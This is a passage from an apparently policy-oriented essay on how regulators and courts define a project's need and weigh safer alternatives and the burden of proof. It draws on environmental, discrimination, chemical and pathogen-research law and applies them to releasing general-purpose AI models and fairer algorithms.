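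Although Miller won, Gleason left the plan in place in May 2026 and told the Forest Service to clarify its purpose and consider a range of growth rates, according to KTOO's *Federal court decides not to scrap Mendenhall Glacier Visitor Center improvement plan* (2026). She saw a "serious possibility" that the Service would reach the same decision, because the visitor centre was already overcrowded. The Juneau Empire reported that the Service may not increase commercial permits until it has complied.

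Agencies seldom lose such cases. Mandelker found that most courts upheld the agency's statement of need, and judges have become more deferential since the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on the Utah railway. The law firm WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) reviewed dozens of later decisions and found that agencies had won more than 80% of them, listing the Alaska ruling among the exceptions. In October 2025 a federal appeals court upheld a Forest Service plan to cut down trees burned by wildfires, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams. The court found it reasonable for the Service to put safety first in defining the need and to examine only two alternatives in detail.

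### Projects that do not need to be near water

The federal rules on filling wetlands leave a developer less room to define a project's purpose so narrowly that no alternative would meet it. Under the Clean Water Act, the Army Corps of Engineers may not issue a permit if a practicable alternative would do less damage to the aquatic environment and cause no other serious environmental harm. For wetlands and other "special aquatic sites", officials first identify the project's basic purpose and ask whether it requires a location in or beside such a site. A shopping centre, unlike a marina, doesn't have to be on the water. If the purpose doesn't require such a location, officials presume that practicable alternatives exist elsewhere, and the developer has to show clearly that they do not.

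This rule lets the Corps counter the most obvious evasion. If a builder says the purpose is to provide waterfront homes, the Corps can treat the basic purpose as housing, which can go on dry land. The builder's aims matter again at the next step, when the Corps considers cost, technology and logistics "in light of overall project purposes" to decide whether an alternative is practicable.

Those overall purposes can be defined in the applicant's favor. In a case over six permits to turn 5,200 acres of Louisiana wetland into farmland, published in the Environmental Law Reporter (1985), a federal appeals court held that the Corps had a duty to consider what the applicants wanted to achieve. A court in Oregon upheld a permit for an electronics company to fill 10.4 acres of wetland for a chip factory, even though a chip factory doesn't need to be in a wetland. The court found that the Corps had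 not defined the purpose too narrowly, given the company's legitimate economic reasons for its choice, according to the summary in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Northwest Envtl. Defense Ctr. v. Wood* (1996). The presumption requires developers to justify building in wetlands, but it doesn't prevent them from building there if they have good reasons.

### "Equally effective" and its rivals

Once officials have settled the need, they must decide how well an alternative has to meet it. Discrimination law has used several phrases for this. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court said a worker could win by showing that another test "would also serve" the employer's legitimate interest. The federal guidelines of 1978 told employers to choose the less harmful of two procedures if they were "substantially equally valid". In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), the Court required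 alternatives to be "equally effective" and counted their cost against them. Two years later, Congress told courts to return to the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that decision, but did not put a new phrase in the statute. Lawyers therefore still argue over how closely an alternative must match the original.

Housing rules have swung in the same way. HUD's 2020 rule would have required an alternative to be equally effective without "materially greater costs", but a court blocked it before it took effect. Under the 2023 rule, it is enough that another practice "could" serve the defendant's interest. For credit, the test in the official commentary used until July 2026 was whether less harmful means could reasonably meet the lender's need "as well".

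| Wording | Where it comes from | Room for lower performance |
|---|---|---|
| "equally effective" | *Wards Cove*, on employment | None |
| "substantially equally valid" | Federal employment guidelines, 1978 | A little |
| "could be served by another practice" | HUD's 2023 housing rule | Some, if the practice still serves the interest |
| "suitable" | REACH, on chemicals | Some, if the substitute is feasible |
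| "practicable" | Federal wetlands rules | Some, in light of the project's purposes |
| "feasible, equally efficacious" | US framework for pathogen research, 2017 | None |

The phrases differ in more than strictness. "Equally effective" makes the original design the benchmark, while "would also serve" can set a pass mark that any design might reach. In the earlier formula, the first kind of standard is P(a) ≥ P(d) − ε, with ε at or near zero. The second can be written without mentioning the original's performance:

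P(a) ≥ T

T is the level of performance that satisfies the need. If the original performs far above T, an alternative can perform clearly worse and still qualify.

REACH's word, "suitable", leaves more to judgement. The Commission must consider whether switching would reduce the overall risk and whether the substitute is technically and economically feasible for the applicant. The applicant's circumstances therefore affect κ, the largest extra cost the law will impose. A substitute might be feasible for a large company with its own laboratory but not for a small electroplating shop.

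### A hiring model under two tolerances

In this invented example, an employer receives 10,000 applications, half from women and half from men, and uses a model to choose 2,000 people to interview. A second model costs the same to run. Interviewers later judge which of the people chosen are qualified.

| | Original model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Men interviewed | 1,250 (25%) | 1,100 (22%) |
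| Women interviewed | 750 (15%) | 900 (18%) |
| Gap between men and women | 10 points | 4 points |
| Interviewees judged qualified | 1,600 (80%) | 1,580 (79%) |

In this example, δ, the smallest reduction in the gap worth acting on, is 2 points. If the tolerance ε is half a point, the alternative needs a success rate of at least 79.5%. Its rate is 79%, so it does not qualify and the employer may keep the original model. If ε is 2 points, the alternative needs only 78%, so it qualifies. Because it also cuts the gap by 6 points, which is more than δ, the original model fails the test.

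Under the alternative model, the employer would interview 20 fewer qualified people, and 150 interviews would go to women instead of men. Under the federal guidelines' rule of thumb, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Women's rate is 60% of men's under the original model and about 82% under the alternative, so switching would bring the employer above that threshold.

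The data are also too imprecise for the strict tolerance. If each success rate came from a separate sample of 2,000 interviews, the difference between the two rates would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. A one-point loss could easily be chance, so the employer might be keeping the original model because of noise.

Changing the stated need can affect the result as much as changing ε. Suppose the employer has only 200 jobs to fill. The original model is slightly better if the employer needs as many qualified interviewees as possible, but if it needs only enough to fill the jobs, both models supply more than seven times that number. The alternative then passes even if the law allows no shortfall. The employer could reply that it wants the best 200 people, which might be true, but it would then have to measure how well each model finds them.

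### Evans on the "same question"

The strictest wording in the comparison comes from P3CO, the US government's framework for research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These pathogens are germs that could cause a pandemic and that scientists have made more transmissible or more deadly. The debate over this research began in 2011, when two teams altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals through the air. The government paused funding for some work of this kind in 2014 and ended the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted the framework.

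One of the framework's eight conditions for funding was that there be "no feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods to address the same question" at less risk. In *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, the philosopher Nicholas Evans (2018) argues that this condition is far too permissive and that it is hard to see which experiments it would exclude. In the life sciences, a change of method usually changes the question at least slightly. For example, a study of isolated virus proteins might show which changes help a virus attach to human cells, but not that a live virus with those changes can spread through the air. Supporters of the riskier work say only their method can show that.

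Evans finds a few cases where the condition would work. For example, a scientist who wants to know whether a virus with a substituted surface protein can attach to human cells could answer that exact question with a weakened virus, or with the protein alone. But the studies that alarmed people typically looked for the mutations that make a virus behave differently, and safer experiments answer only related questions. Evans would count the safer experiments as alternatives if they served the same purposes, such as developing vaccines or monitoring viruses in the wild.

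Evans rejects a possible objection that officials should only check whether a project's benefits exceed its risks and leave the choice of questions to scientists. He answers that funders already choose among questions, and that supporters of the risky research justify it by its practical uses. An analysis for the government had found the research uniquely useful for only 9 of 24 scientific and public health goals on influenza, and for 3 of 13 on coronaviruses. For the rest, it was one of several methods. Evans answers an appeal to scientific freedom by arguing that society already limits that freedom to protect people, as in experiments on human subjects. He considers it a small further limit to ask a scientist to choose a safer question that serves the same aim.

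A third defence relies on the government's biosecurity advisers, who recommended considering methods that provide the "same or very similar information". Evans thinks this helps, but that nobody can judge similarity without knowing what the information is for. The 2011 experiments identified exact genetic changes in particular laboratory strains. There are few substitutes for these experiments if someone wants to look for those exact changes in nature. But safer methods may be as good or better for learning which kinds of change are likely in wild viruses, since the laboratory changes might never occur outside the laboratory.

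The last objection is that a separate condition already required the benefits to justify the risks, so a well-chosen threshold would exclude bad projects. Evans replies with a numerical example. A risky experiment has a 90% chance of producing a vaccine that saves 10 million people and a 0.01% chance of starting a pandemic that kills 1 billion. It would be expected to save 9 million lives and cause 100,000 deaths, for a net of 8.9 million lives saved. A safer experiment has the same probabilities, but its vaccine would save 9.9 million people and its pandemic would kill 10 million. It would be expected to save 8.91 million lives and cause 1,000 deaths, for a net of 8.909 million.

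Both experiments easily pass a risk-benefit test, but the safer one has a net expected benefit 9,000 lives higher. Under the framework's wording, it would not count as an alternative because it is 1% less effective. A reviewer who required equal efficacy would accept about 99,000 more expected pandemic deaths to gain 90,000 more expected lives saved by the vaccine.

Evans's criticism of the wording is convincing, but his remedy brings back the difficulty Thomas raised. "Developing vaccines" is a broader aim than "finding the mutations that let this strain spread", and reviewers would have to decide which one the project serves. Evans welcomes that, because it would force scientists and officials to state what they want the research to achieve. He also suggests funding studies that rank experiments by risk and describe when the riskier ones are justified, so that reviewers could build something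 like case law. He accepts that some risky work may pass. For example, the government let certain studies of the MERS coronavirus resume early because they aimed to develop an animal model of the disease, and he thinks the method may have been uniquely suited to that.

### Replacing the function, or questioning the need

Chemists who look for substitutes also choose how broadly to define what a substance does. Thermal paper for shop receipts often contained bisphenol A, which reacts with a dye when the printer heats it. If the need is a chemical that develops the dye, the only alternatives are other such chemicals. If the need is a printed receipt, the shop could use another kind of printer. If the need is proof of purchase, the shop could send an email. Functional substitution means looking for another way to perform the function, which may involve no chemical at all.

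In *Improving the Identification, Evaluation, Adoption and Development of Safer Alternatives*, a report for the European Chemicals Agency, Tickner and Jacobs (2016) quote a common definition of substitution that includes achieving "an equivalent functionality via technological or organisational measures". They found that the analyses companies and authorities wrote under REACH often considered too narrow a range of ways to perform a chemical's function. They also found that few authorities had the engineering expertise to judge whether an alternative would work, and most did not regard this as their job. A broad definition of the need helps little if the officials applying it can't assess the extra options.

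The EU's "essential use" test goes further because regulators would also decide whether the need should be met at all. *REACHing For Resilience*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, says the Commission's proposal would let a company use one of the most harmful substances only if no acceptable alternative existed and the use was either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. A water-repellent coating might be essential on a surgeon's gown but not on a ski jacket, even if no other coating repelled water as well on either. The jacket's maker could argue under an ordinary alternatives test that skiers wanted the best available coating, but under the essential use test that argument would fail before anyone compared the coatings.

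The Commission also proposed judging an alternative by whether its performance is acceptable to society, which is closer to setting a minimum standard than to comparing it with the original. The EU has not added the essential use test to REACH's authorisation procedure.

The test appeals to people who think a trivial benefit cannot justify a serious hazard, but it also lets officials rank other people's purposes. Someone who skis in freezing rain may regard a dry jacket as a safety matter, and companies would have a strong incentive to describe their products as critical. The test is easiest to defend when the hazard is severe and the use is clearly minor, but officials also have to decide the cases in between.

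### What a general-purpose model is for

A hiring model or a receipt has a fairly definite function, but a general-purpose AI model writes software, drafts letters, explains medical results and answers questions about viruses, and people find new uses for it after its release. Its developer can therefore describe the need in almost any way. The most convenient description for the developer would be "a model at least as capable as ours". A safer version would meet that need only if it matched the original on every task the developer listed, so a version whose safety measures reduced performance on any of those tasks would not qualify.

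This definition also raises the standard for a safer alternative each time the developer makes its model more capable, even if most customers were satisfied with the previous version. A fixed level of performance, T, would not rise. The developer can fairly object that customers pay for higher capability, and that a model that can finish a week's programming meets a need that last year's model did not. In that case, the developer can name the programming tasks, and a regulator can test whether a safer design completes them.

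The environmental cases suggest how courts might treat other descriptions. A company might say it needs to release a model before a rival does. Under Thomas's approach, that aim would deserve some weight because it is the applicant's own. Under Cudahy's, the regulator would ask what the model was for and would not accept beating a rival as an answer. The company also could not sign a contract to supply a dangerous capability and then cite the contract as the need. A forecast that customers will want AI agents to work for weeks without supervision raises the problem from the Mendenhall case, because demand for such agents depends partly on whether companies are allowed to sell them.

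Defining the need by use is the most direct way to narrow it, and the EU's AI Act already classes some systems as high-risk by their purpose. For a general-purpose model, a regulator could list the main uses and compare designs on each. For example, it could compare the model with a version trained without detailed virology papers. It would then have to combine the results across uses, and its method could affect the conclusion.

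| Use | Share of requests | Tasks completed, original | Tasks completed, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Writing | 39% | 90% | 90% |
| Virology | 1% | 80% | 20% |

If the regulator averages the results by share of requests, the original completes 89.9% of tasks and the alternative 89.3%, so the alternative meets the need when ε is one point. If the regulator requires the alternative to come within one point on every use, it fails on virology. That requirement would let a developer rule out any alternative by finding one rare task that it does badly. Averaging has the opposite fault, since it gives a virologist's request the same weight as a request for a birthday poem. Weighting each use by its value would be better in principle, but someone would have to decide how much more a vaccine is worth than a poem.

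Defining the need by user avoids part of this problem. Almost everyone who uses the model for programming or writing could use the version without virology, and the few laboratories that need the original could apply for access to it. The Illinois bill uses a similar idea when it refers to "intended and legitimate users". But it is hard to decide who is legitimate. Checks on users cost money, impostors may pass them, and a careful scientist at a small or poor institution may not. A developer could also call everyone an intended user, which would make this definition as broad as the first.

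The broadest definition of the need is a public purpose. A regulator might say that society needs faster vaccine development, then compare the model with a specialised tool for that task, or with more funding for laboratories. This would follow Evans's advice to start from the ends, and it would prevent a company from treating its business plan as the need. But officials would have to judge what society needs from a technology whose uses nobody can fully predict. A regulator who had listed the public purposes of the internet in 1990 would have missed most of them. For ordinary software, such mistakes would probably do more harm than the requirement did good. Officials would have far fewer purposes to rank if they asked the question only about dangerous capabilities, just as the EU proposed to ask it only about the most harmful chemicals.

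Defining the need by both use and user looks more workable for most releases, and the wetlands rule suggests how to prevent developers from abusing that definition. A regulator could ask whether a product's basic purpose depends on a dangerous capability. Customer service does not depend on knowing how to make a virus more contagious, just as a shopping centre does not depend on a marsh. If the purpose does not depend on the capability, the regulator would presume that a version without it could serve that purpose. The regulator would also need authority to state the purpose itself. Officials at the Corps already had to "exercise independent judgment in defining the purpose and need for the project" under the Corps's own regulations, which Cudahy cited against it.

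Presuming that a less risky design exists would not help when the useful capability is also the dangerous one. A company that sells a tool for finding software flaws, so that its customers can fix them, can't remove the ability to find flaws, which attackers also want. The tool needs that ability just as a marina needs to be on the water. The alternatives worth comparing would be different ways of offering the tool, such as limiting it to code the customer owns or giving software makers access first.

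## Who has to prove it, and what proof costs

Comparing ways of offering that tool requires evidence that may not exist. The company may not know how many customers could manage with a version limited to their own code, or how many attackers would get around the limit. Someone still has to decide, and if the evidence doesn't settle the question, the side with the burden of proof loses.

Lawyers divide the burden of proof in two. A party with the burden of production has to produce enough evidence for a reasonable judge to rule in its favour. A party with the burden of persuasion has to convince the judge, and it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose a challenger says the company should have limited the tool to customers' own code. If the company has only the burden of production, a sworn statement from an engineer that the limit would make the tool far less useful may be enough,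 and the challenger then has to show that the engineer is wrong. If the company has the burden of persuasion, it may have to build the limited version and test it.

When the evidence is close, the outcome can depend on who has to prove the case, as it did in a dispute over a Maryland boy's schooling. Brian Schaffer's parents thought the local school district had offered him an inadequate education plan and wanted it to pay for a private school. An administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden of persuasion on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district, and the same judge found the evidence "truly balanced" and ruled for the parents, according to Quimbee's summary of the case, *Schaffer v. Weast*. In 2005 the U.S. Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents in *Schaffer v. Weast* because it usually falls on whoever asks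 for relief. The Court accepted that a burden on schools might make them spend more on preparing plans and presenting evidence, but Congress had not said that the money should go there.

Which side should lose a tie depends on which mistake is worse. Let p be the chance, when the evidence is balanced, that a suitable safer alternative really exists. Let H be the avoidable harm if the riskier design is released anyway, and V the value people lose if the law blocks a design that had no substitute. Putting the burden on the developer does less damage if

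p × H > (1 − p) × V

Suppose regulators cannot tell whether each of 40 models has a suitable alternative, and 16 of them do. Regulators would wrongly block 24 models if they ruled against every developer, or allow 16 avoidable risks if they ruled for every developer. Here p is 0.4, so the burden of proof belongs on the developer only if H is more than 1.5 times V.

The burden of proof also affects how many cases remain undecided. The precautionary argument is that developers will gather more evidence if evenly balanced evidence counts against them. This argument is strongest where gathering evidence takes little time or money.

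### From *Griggs* to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

US discrimination law has moved the burden of proof back and forth between employers and workers. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court put "on the employer the burden of showing" that a job requirement was related to the job. Four years later, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, the Court made workers responsible for finding alternatives. It treated a suitable alternative as evidence that the employer was using its tests as a "pretext" for discrimination.

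The U.S. Supreme Court case *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) concerned salmon canneries in Alaska. Filipino and Alaska Native workers held most of the unskilled jobs on the canning lines, and white workers held most of the better-paid jobs. The Court held, five to four, that the canneries only had to produce evidence of a business justification. The burden of persuasion stayed with the workers, who also had to trace the disparity to specific hiring practices.

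The majority did not think this was too much to ask, because plaintiffs could demand employers' records before trial and federal guidelines required many employers to record the effects of each hiring test. It conceded in a footnote that the guidelines exempted seasonal jobs from some record-keeping, so the canneries may not have had to keep the records the workers needed.

Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, *Public Law 102-166*, which names *Wards Cove* in its statement of purposes. Under the Act, an employer must "demonstrate" that a practice is job related and consistent with business necessity, and the worker must demonstrate the alternative. The Act defines "demonstrate" as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion, so whoever must demonstrate a point loses on it if the evidence is evenly balanced.

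Other countries put more of the burden on employers. In Canada, Tawney Meiorin lost her job as a forest firefighter because she took 49 seconds too long to run 2.5 kilometres. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled for her in 1999 because the government had not shown that firefighters needed to run that fast to work safely. Under the test named after her, the employer has to show that it could not accommodate the worker without undue hardship, which usually means explaining why other standards would not work.

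For a short time, US credit regulators also expected lenders to look for alternatives themselves. The CFPB's report on its fair lending work in 2023 called on lenders to search for less discriminatory versions of their credit-scoring models, even if nobody had sued (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025, *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*). The bureau applied this expectation through its examiners, who could tell a lender to search and report back, but it did not change who had to prove what in court. The bureau's 2026 rule on disparate impact removed the legal basis for the expectation.

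### Two chemical laws with opposite burdens

Under REACH, a company that claims no suitable alternative exists has to prove it. The EU's General Court enforced this in 2019, after Sweden challenged a permit for two lead-based pigments used in paint. The court held that the Commission must refuse a permit if significant doubt remains about alternatives, and it annulled this one because the Commission had not resolved such doubts.

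The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the burden of proof on the regulator. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk and that its own rule was the "least burdensome" one that would protect people adequately. The second requirement was also an alternatives test, but it applied to the rule rather than the chemical, and the harm to be limited was the burden on industry. The EPA had to prove that no gentler rule, such as a warning label or a limit on use, would meet the need for adequate protection.

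The EPA began work on asbestos in 1979, and a panel it appointed reviewed more than a hundred studies. In 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. The Environmental Law Reporter notes that this was the agency's first use of that part of the law to ban a dangerous substance. The agency estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future lives, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. That comes to between $2 million and $5.4 million per life.

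Asbestos companies and others sued, and the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The EPA had compared only two situations, one with no new rules under the Act and one with no asbestos production. It had considered five versions of the ban, but they differed only in their dates. The court said the agency should have started with the least burdensome option and worked upwards, calculating the costs and benefits of each. The EPA had not done this because it believed no level of exposure was safe. The judges replied that Congress had not asked the agency to reduce the risk to zero.

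The court also objected to the cost of some parts of the ban. By the EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. The agency's strongest case was for banning asbestos in brakes and similar products, which accounted for nearly three-quarters of the expected benefits at a much lower cost per life. The judges said they might have upheld the ban on asbestos brakes in new vehicles if the agency had properly considered and rejected the less burdensome options. They also faulted the EPA for not studying whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would cause more road deaths.

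Once a company produced credible evidence that a substitute was dangerous, the court required the EPA to compare that substitute's dangers with those of asbestos. "A death is a death," the court wrote, whichever product caused it. It did not expect the agency to find and test every substitute itself. The court sent the rule back to the EPA but later clarified that bans on products no longer being made could stand (Fifth Circuit, 1992). Rothschild (2024) writes that the EPA never again tried to ban a chemical under the old law, which many people came to see as having no practical force.

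Congress removed the words "least burdensome" in 2016, so the EPA no longer has to prove that every gentler rule would fail. The agency now decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering cost. If the chemical does, the agency must issue a rule that removes that risk. Before banning a use, it must still consider costs and whether feasible, safer substitutes will be available, but only as far as practicable. It can also temporarily exempt a critical use that has no feasible safer alternative. In 2024 the EPA used its new powers to ban chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos still imported into the United States, and industry groups challenged that ban in the Fifth Circuit too.

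### Whether algorithms make claims easier to prove

Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that software makes disparate impact easier to prove. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, so an expert can feed it thousands of applications and measure the results by race or sex. Claimants who challenge an AI system usually cannot examine the model, which seems to put them in a worse position than the EPA was, but a hiring manager's mind is also a black box, and no one can rerun it under controlled conditions.

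An algorithm is also easier to identify as the practice that caused a disparity than many managers' separate decisions are. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a class action on behalf of about 1.5 million women at Wal-Mart, partly because thousands of managers had made their own decisions. In 2025 a federal court described screening software from the company Workday as a "unified policy" and provisionally let applicants across the country join one case. Alternatives to an algorithm's design are easier to specify and test too. A programmer can remove an input that is correlated with race, retrain the model on more representative data or try a simpler model, and measure the difference.

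Kim and Eisler blame the shortage of successful lawsuits on missing information. Many applicants do not know that software screened them, and they see only their own results. The plaintiff in the Workday case applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them. One rejection came in less than an hour. Kim and Eisler would allow testers to submit made-up applications to these systems, make companies report outcomes by group, and let regulators demand overall results without source code.

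These reforms would help claimants prove that a disparity exists, but would help them less to prove that another model would have reduced it, because they would still lack the data and computing power to train one. Kim and Eisler also expect companies to struggle to justify models they cannot interpret. They may overestimate this difficulty, because federal guidelines have long let employers justify a test by showing that its scores predict job performance, which they can do without knowing how the model works.

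### Estimating the best possible model from small ones

Cen and colleagues try to make it possible for a claimant to show that a better model exists without building one. Their claimant has little money or data and no access to the contested model.

On a chart where each point is a model, one axis shows the model's loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from what happened, and the other shows the gap between two groups' average scores. The Pareto frontier is the line of best available trade-offs, where reducing the gap means accepting a higher loss. If the contested model is off the line, another model of the same size could have a smaller gap and be at least as accurate. The further off the line it is, the easier the alternative should have been to find.

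Finding the line normally means training many models as large as the contested one, which costs more than building a single alternative. Cen and colleagues derive a formula in which model size and the amount of training data move the whole line up or down without changing its shape. In simplified form,

L(Δ) = S(Δ) + k / N^α + k / D^β

L(Δ) is the lowest loss possible with a gap of Δ, and S(Δ) gives the shape of the line. N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model, and D is the number of training examples. The constants k, α and β determine how quickly larger models and more data reduce the loss. The claimant trains small models with different penalties for group gaps, uses the results to estimate the shape and the constants, and then enters the sizes of the contested model and its training set into the formula. The full formula has seven constants, so she needs at least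 seven small models.

Suppose the lowest loss with a gap of 4 percentage points is 0.50 for models with 1 million parameters and 0.45 for models with 4 million, and every model has the same amount of training data. If α is 0.5, the formula predicts a loss of about 0.403 for a model with 1 billion parameters and the same gap. A contested model of that size with a loss of 0.415 and a gap of 10 points would therefore have a fairer and more accurate alternative.

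The defendant would have to provide test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data used to train it. It could keep the model itself secret. Cen and colleagues consider this less intrusive than what claimants have requested in past cases.

So far they have tested the method only on synthetic data describing 10,000 people with 20 traits each. They trained models at 100 penalty settings, with three runs at each, far more than seven. The formula matched the measured frontiers well but not perfectly, and several sets of constants fit about equally well. They varied the size of the models but not the amount of data. The formula also covers only one measure of accuracy and one of fairness, but an employer might defend its model with a different measure, such as how long new employees stay.

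The choice of constants could decide a case. Researchers often assume that α is 0.5, but Cen and colleagues used 0.7 in one of the curves they fitted to their own experiment. In the earlier example, using 0.7 raises the predicted loss to about 0.420, which is worse than the contested model's 0.415. The claimant can then no longer show an equally accurate alternative. She could estimate α better by training models of more sizes, but that would cost more.

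Cen and colleagues argue that their method is conservative because experiments with small models rarely find the best possible trade-offs. But they also suggest that a claimant might fit the line just below her measured results. That would favour her, and a defendant's expert would surely object.

The law may be another obstacle. Under Title VII, an employer can be liable if it "refuses to adopt an available alternative practice", in the Supreme Court's words in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, and an estimate on a chart is not a practice an employer can adopt. Cen and colleagues admit that courts may want to see an actual model. They suggest that the estimate could then help persuade a judge to give the claimant more access to the data and the model, which may be its best use for now. If she then builds an alternative, she will need fresh data to test it. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What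 Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, found fundamental problems with comparing models without data held back from training.

### Four ways to assign the burden for AI

A legislature writing an alternatives test for AI could choose among four rules. Suppose a small company wants to publish the weights of a biology model. It has tested two filtered versions, and both were much less useful. It has not tested a version hosted on its own servers and open only to vetted laboratories. A rival already runs such a service. The table shows the outcome under each rule if nobody gathered more evidence.

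| Rule | Nobody mentions hosting | A scientist points to the rival's service |
|---|---|---|
| Developer proves that no suitable alternative exists | Company may not publish | Company may not publish |
| Developer proves that it made a reasonable search | Depends on whether a reasonable search would include hosting | Company probably may not publish |
| Challenger names a candidate and developer rebuts it | Company may publish | Company may not publish |
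| Regulator proves that a suitable alternative exists | Company may publish | Company may publish |

Requiring the developer to prove that no less risky alternative exists works best for variations on its own model, since it has the model, the test results and the customer records. It works less well for other companies' designs, because the developer cannot see its rivals' unpublished work. The cost falls hardest on small companies. A $2 million study would take a fifth of a $10 million budget but only a thousandth of a $2 billion one. Trade secrets are easier to protect than in a lawsuit, because the developer can file its evidence with the regulator in confidence. However, outsiders then cannot check that evidence. When the rule leads to a wrong decision, it typically blocks a useful model that has no real substitute.

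Under the duty Black and colleagues propose, the developer would only have to prove that it made a reasonable search, and it already has the evidence in its own test records. A regulator could expect a small company to search for perhaps a few days with standard software, and expect more of a frontier developer. Cen and colleagues say developers could also use their formula to estimate, with little effort, whether a better model is likely to exist. Search records would need protection, because rivals could learn from a company's failed experiments. This rule would allow a design even if a reasonable search had missed a less risky one, and a developer could search hardest where it expected to find nothing. Cen and colleagues therefore want claimants to be able to check for alternatives themselves, even if developers have a duty to search.

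The third rule resembles the Fifth Circuit's approach to asbestos substitutes. A challenger would have to produce credible evidence that a particular alternative might work, and the developer would then have to persuade the regulator that the alternative would not work. Each side would supply the evidence it could get most easily, since outsiders know about published methods and competing products, and the developer knows its own model and customers. Most small developers would spend nothing because nobody would challenge them, though a rival could use weak challenges to delay a release. The developer would have to reveal only its evidence about the named alternative. But outsiders cannot name an option that only the developer knows about, so the rule would miss some of the best alternatives unless developers also had to list the options they had tested.

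A regulator with the burden of proof would have an easier task than the EPA had under the old law, because it would need to find only one suitable alternative rather than rule out every less burdensome measure. But it would depend on developers for information and need the staff and computing power to test designs. Small developers would pay little unless the regulator investigated them. Officials could protect trade secrets by running their tests on the developer's own computers. The rule would let many avoidable risks through, especially when a safety method was too new for officials to have tested.

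The third rule looks best for most AI products, because it requires work only when someone names a plausible alternative. For models that could help cause a catastrophe, H may be so much larger than V that the developer should lose when the evidence is evenly balanced, even if nobody has named an alternative. Requiring the developer to prove that it made a reasonable search for alternatives would achieve this without requiring proof that none exists.

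If a US legislature does not say who has the burden of proof, its choice of procedure may decide the matter. The Labor Department used to award benefits to coal miners with lung disease when the evidence was evenly balanced, under its "true doubt" rule. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rule in 1994, holding that in formal federal hearings the party seeking an order has the burden of persuasion unless a statute provides otherwise. By the same logic, a developer applying for a federal licence would probably have to persuade the regulator, and a regulator trying to take a model off the market would have to prove its case.

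## Whether a less risky design can be found and compared

Whoever has the burden of proof needs a way to find safer designs and compare them with the original. Computer scientists have made good progress on this for models that make simple predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay. They know much less about doing this for frontier models.

### Why equally accurate models differ

Suppose a bank tests two credit models on 1,000 people, 500 from each of two ethnic groups. In each group, 400 people would repay a loan. Neither model approves anyone who would default, and each wrongly rejects 100 people who would repay, so both are 90% accurate. One model makes 20 of its mistakes in the first group and 80 in the second, so it approves 76% of the first group and 64% of the second. The other makes 50 mistakes in each group and approves 70% of both. The bank could close the gap in approval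 rates by choosing this model, without losing accuracy.

Model multiplicity makes such pairs possible because training involves chance. Training software usually picks at random which records to learn from and in what order. Many different models fit the records about equally well, and chance determines which one a training run produces. If the developer selects only for accuracy, the gap between groups can vary a lot from one run to the next.

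*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation by retraining standard models thousands of times on public US data about income, employment and mortgages. The gap between white and non-white people's selection rates often differed by about 20 points between the most and least unequal models, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5 points. More powerful models may vary less, since *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that equally good models disagreed less often when extra capacity had made them more accurate.

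### Comparing models without fresh data

A court could define an alternative as any model that, on the available data, is at least as accurate as the original and has a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues prove that this purely numerical definition fails, because a plaintiff can almost always construct a model that satisfies it, however useless the model is.

In the proof, the plaintiff has the bank's old records, which show who repaid, and a list of the people who applied after the bank started using its model. She writes a rule that approves everyone in the old records who repaid, rejects everyone who defaulted, and approves every later applicant. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and leaves no gap in approval rates among the later applicants, but it doesn't help the bank judge the next customer. No sensible judge would accept it. But a large neural network can memorise its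 training records in much the same way, and there is no clear line between memorising and learning.

Developers test a model on held-out data, records they kept out of training, to check that it hasn't just memorised the training records. In a lawsuit, there may be no held-out data left because both sides have already seen the records. Newer records often lack outcomes, because a loan can take years to go bad and the bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

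Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to consider how well a model could reasonably be expected to work on new people. If a plaintiff's huge neural network beats a bank's simple formula on old records, the court should suspect that the network has memorised them. Scores on a representative dataset are usually enough to compare two models of the same type.

New data can also make a developer look careless when it was only unlucky. A bank might choose between two models that seem identical during development, then learn from later applications that the one it rejected has a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues think the earlier data are the better basis for judging the bank's choice, and that all the data together are the best guide to what it should do next. A regulator that reviews a model before release avoids some of these problems because it can write new tests and keep them secret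 from the developer.

### How hard the search is

Laufer and colleagues show that making a model fairer is mathematically certain to reduce its accuracy only if the model is already close to perfect. This weakens one reason a company might give for not looking for a fairer model, which is that fairness always reduces accuracy.

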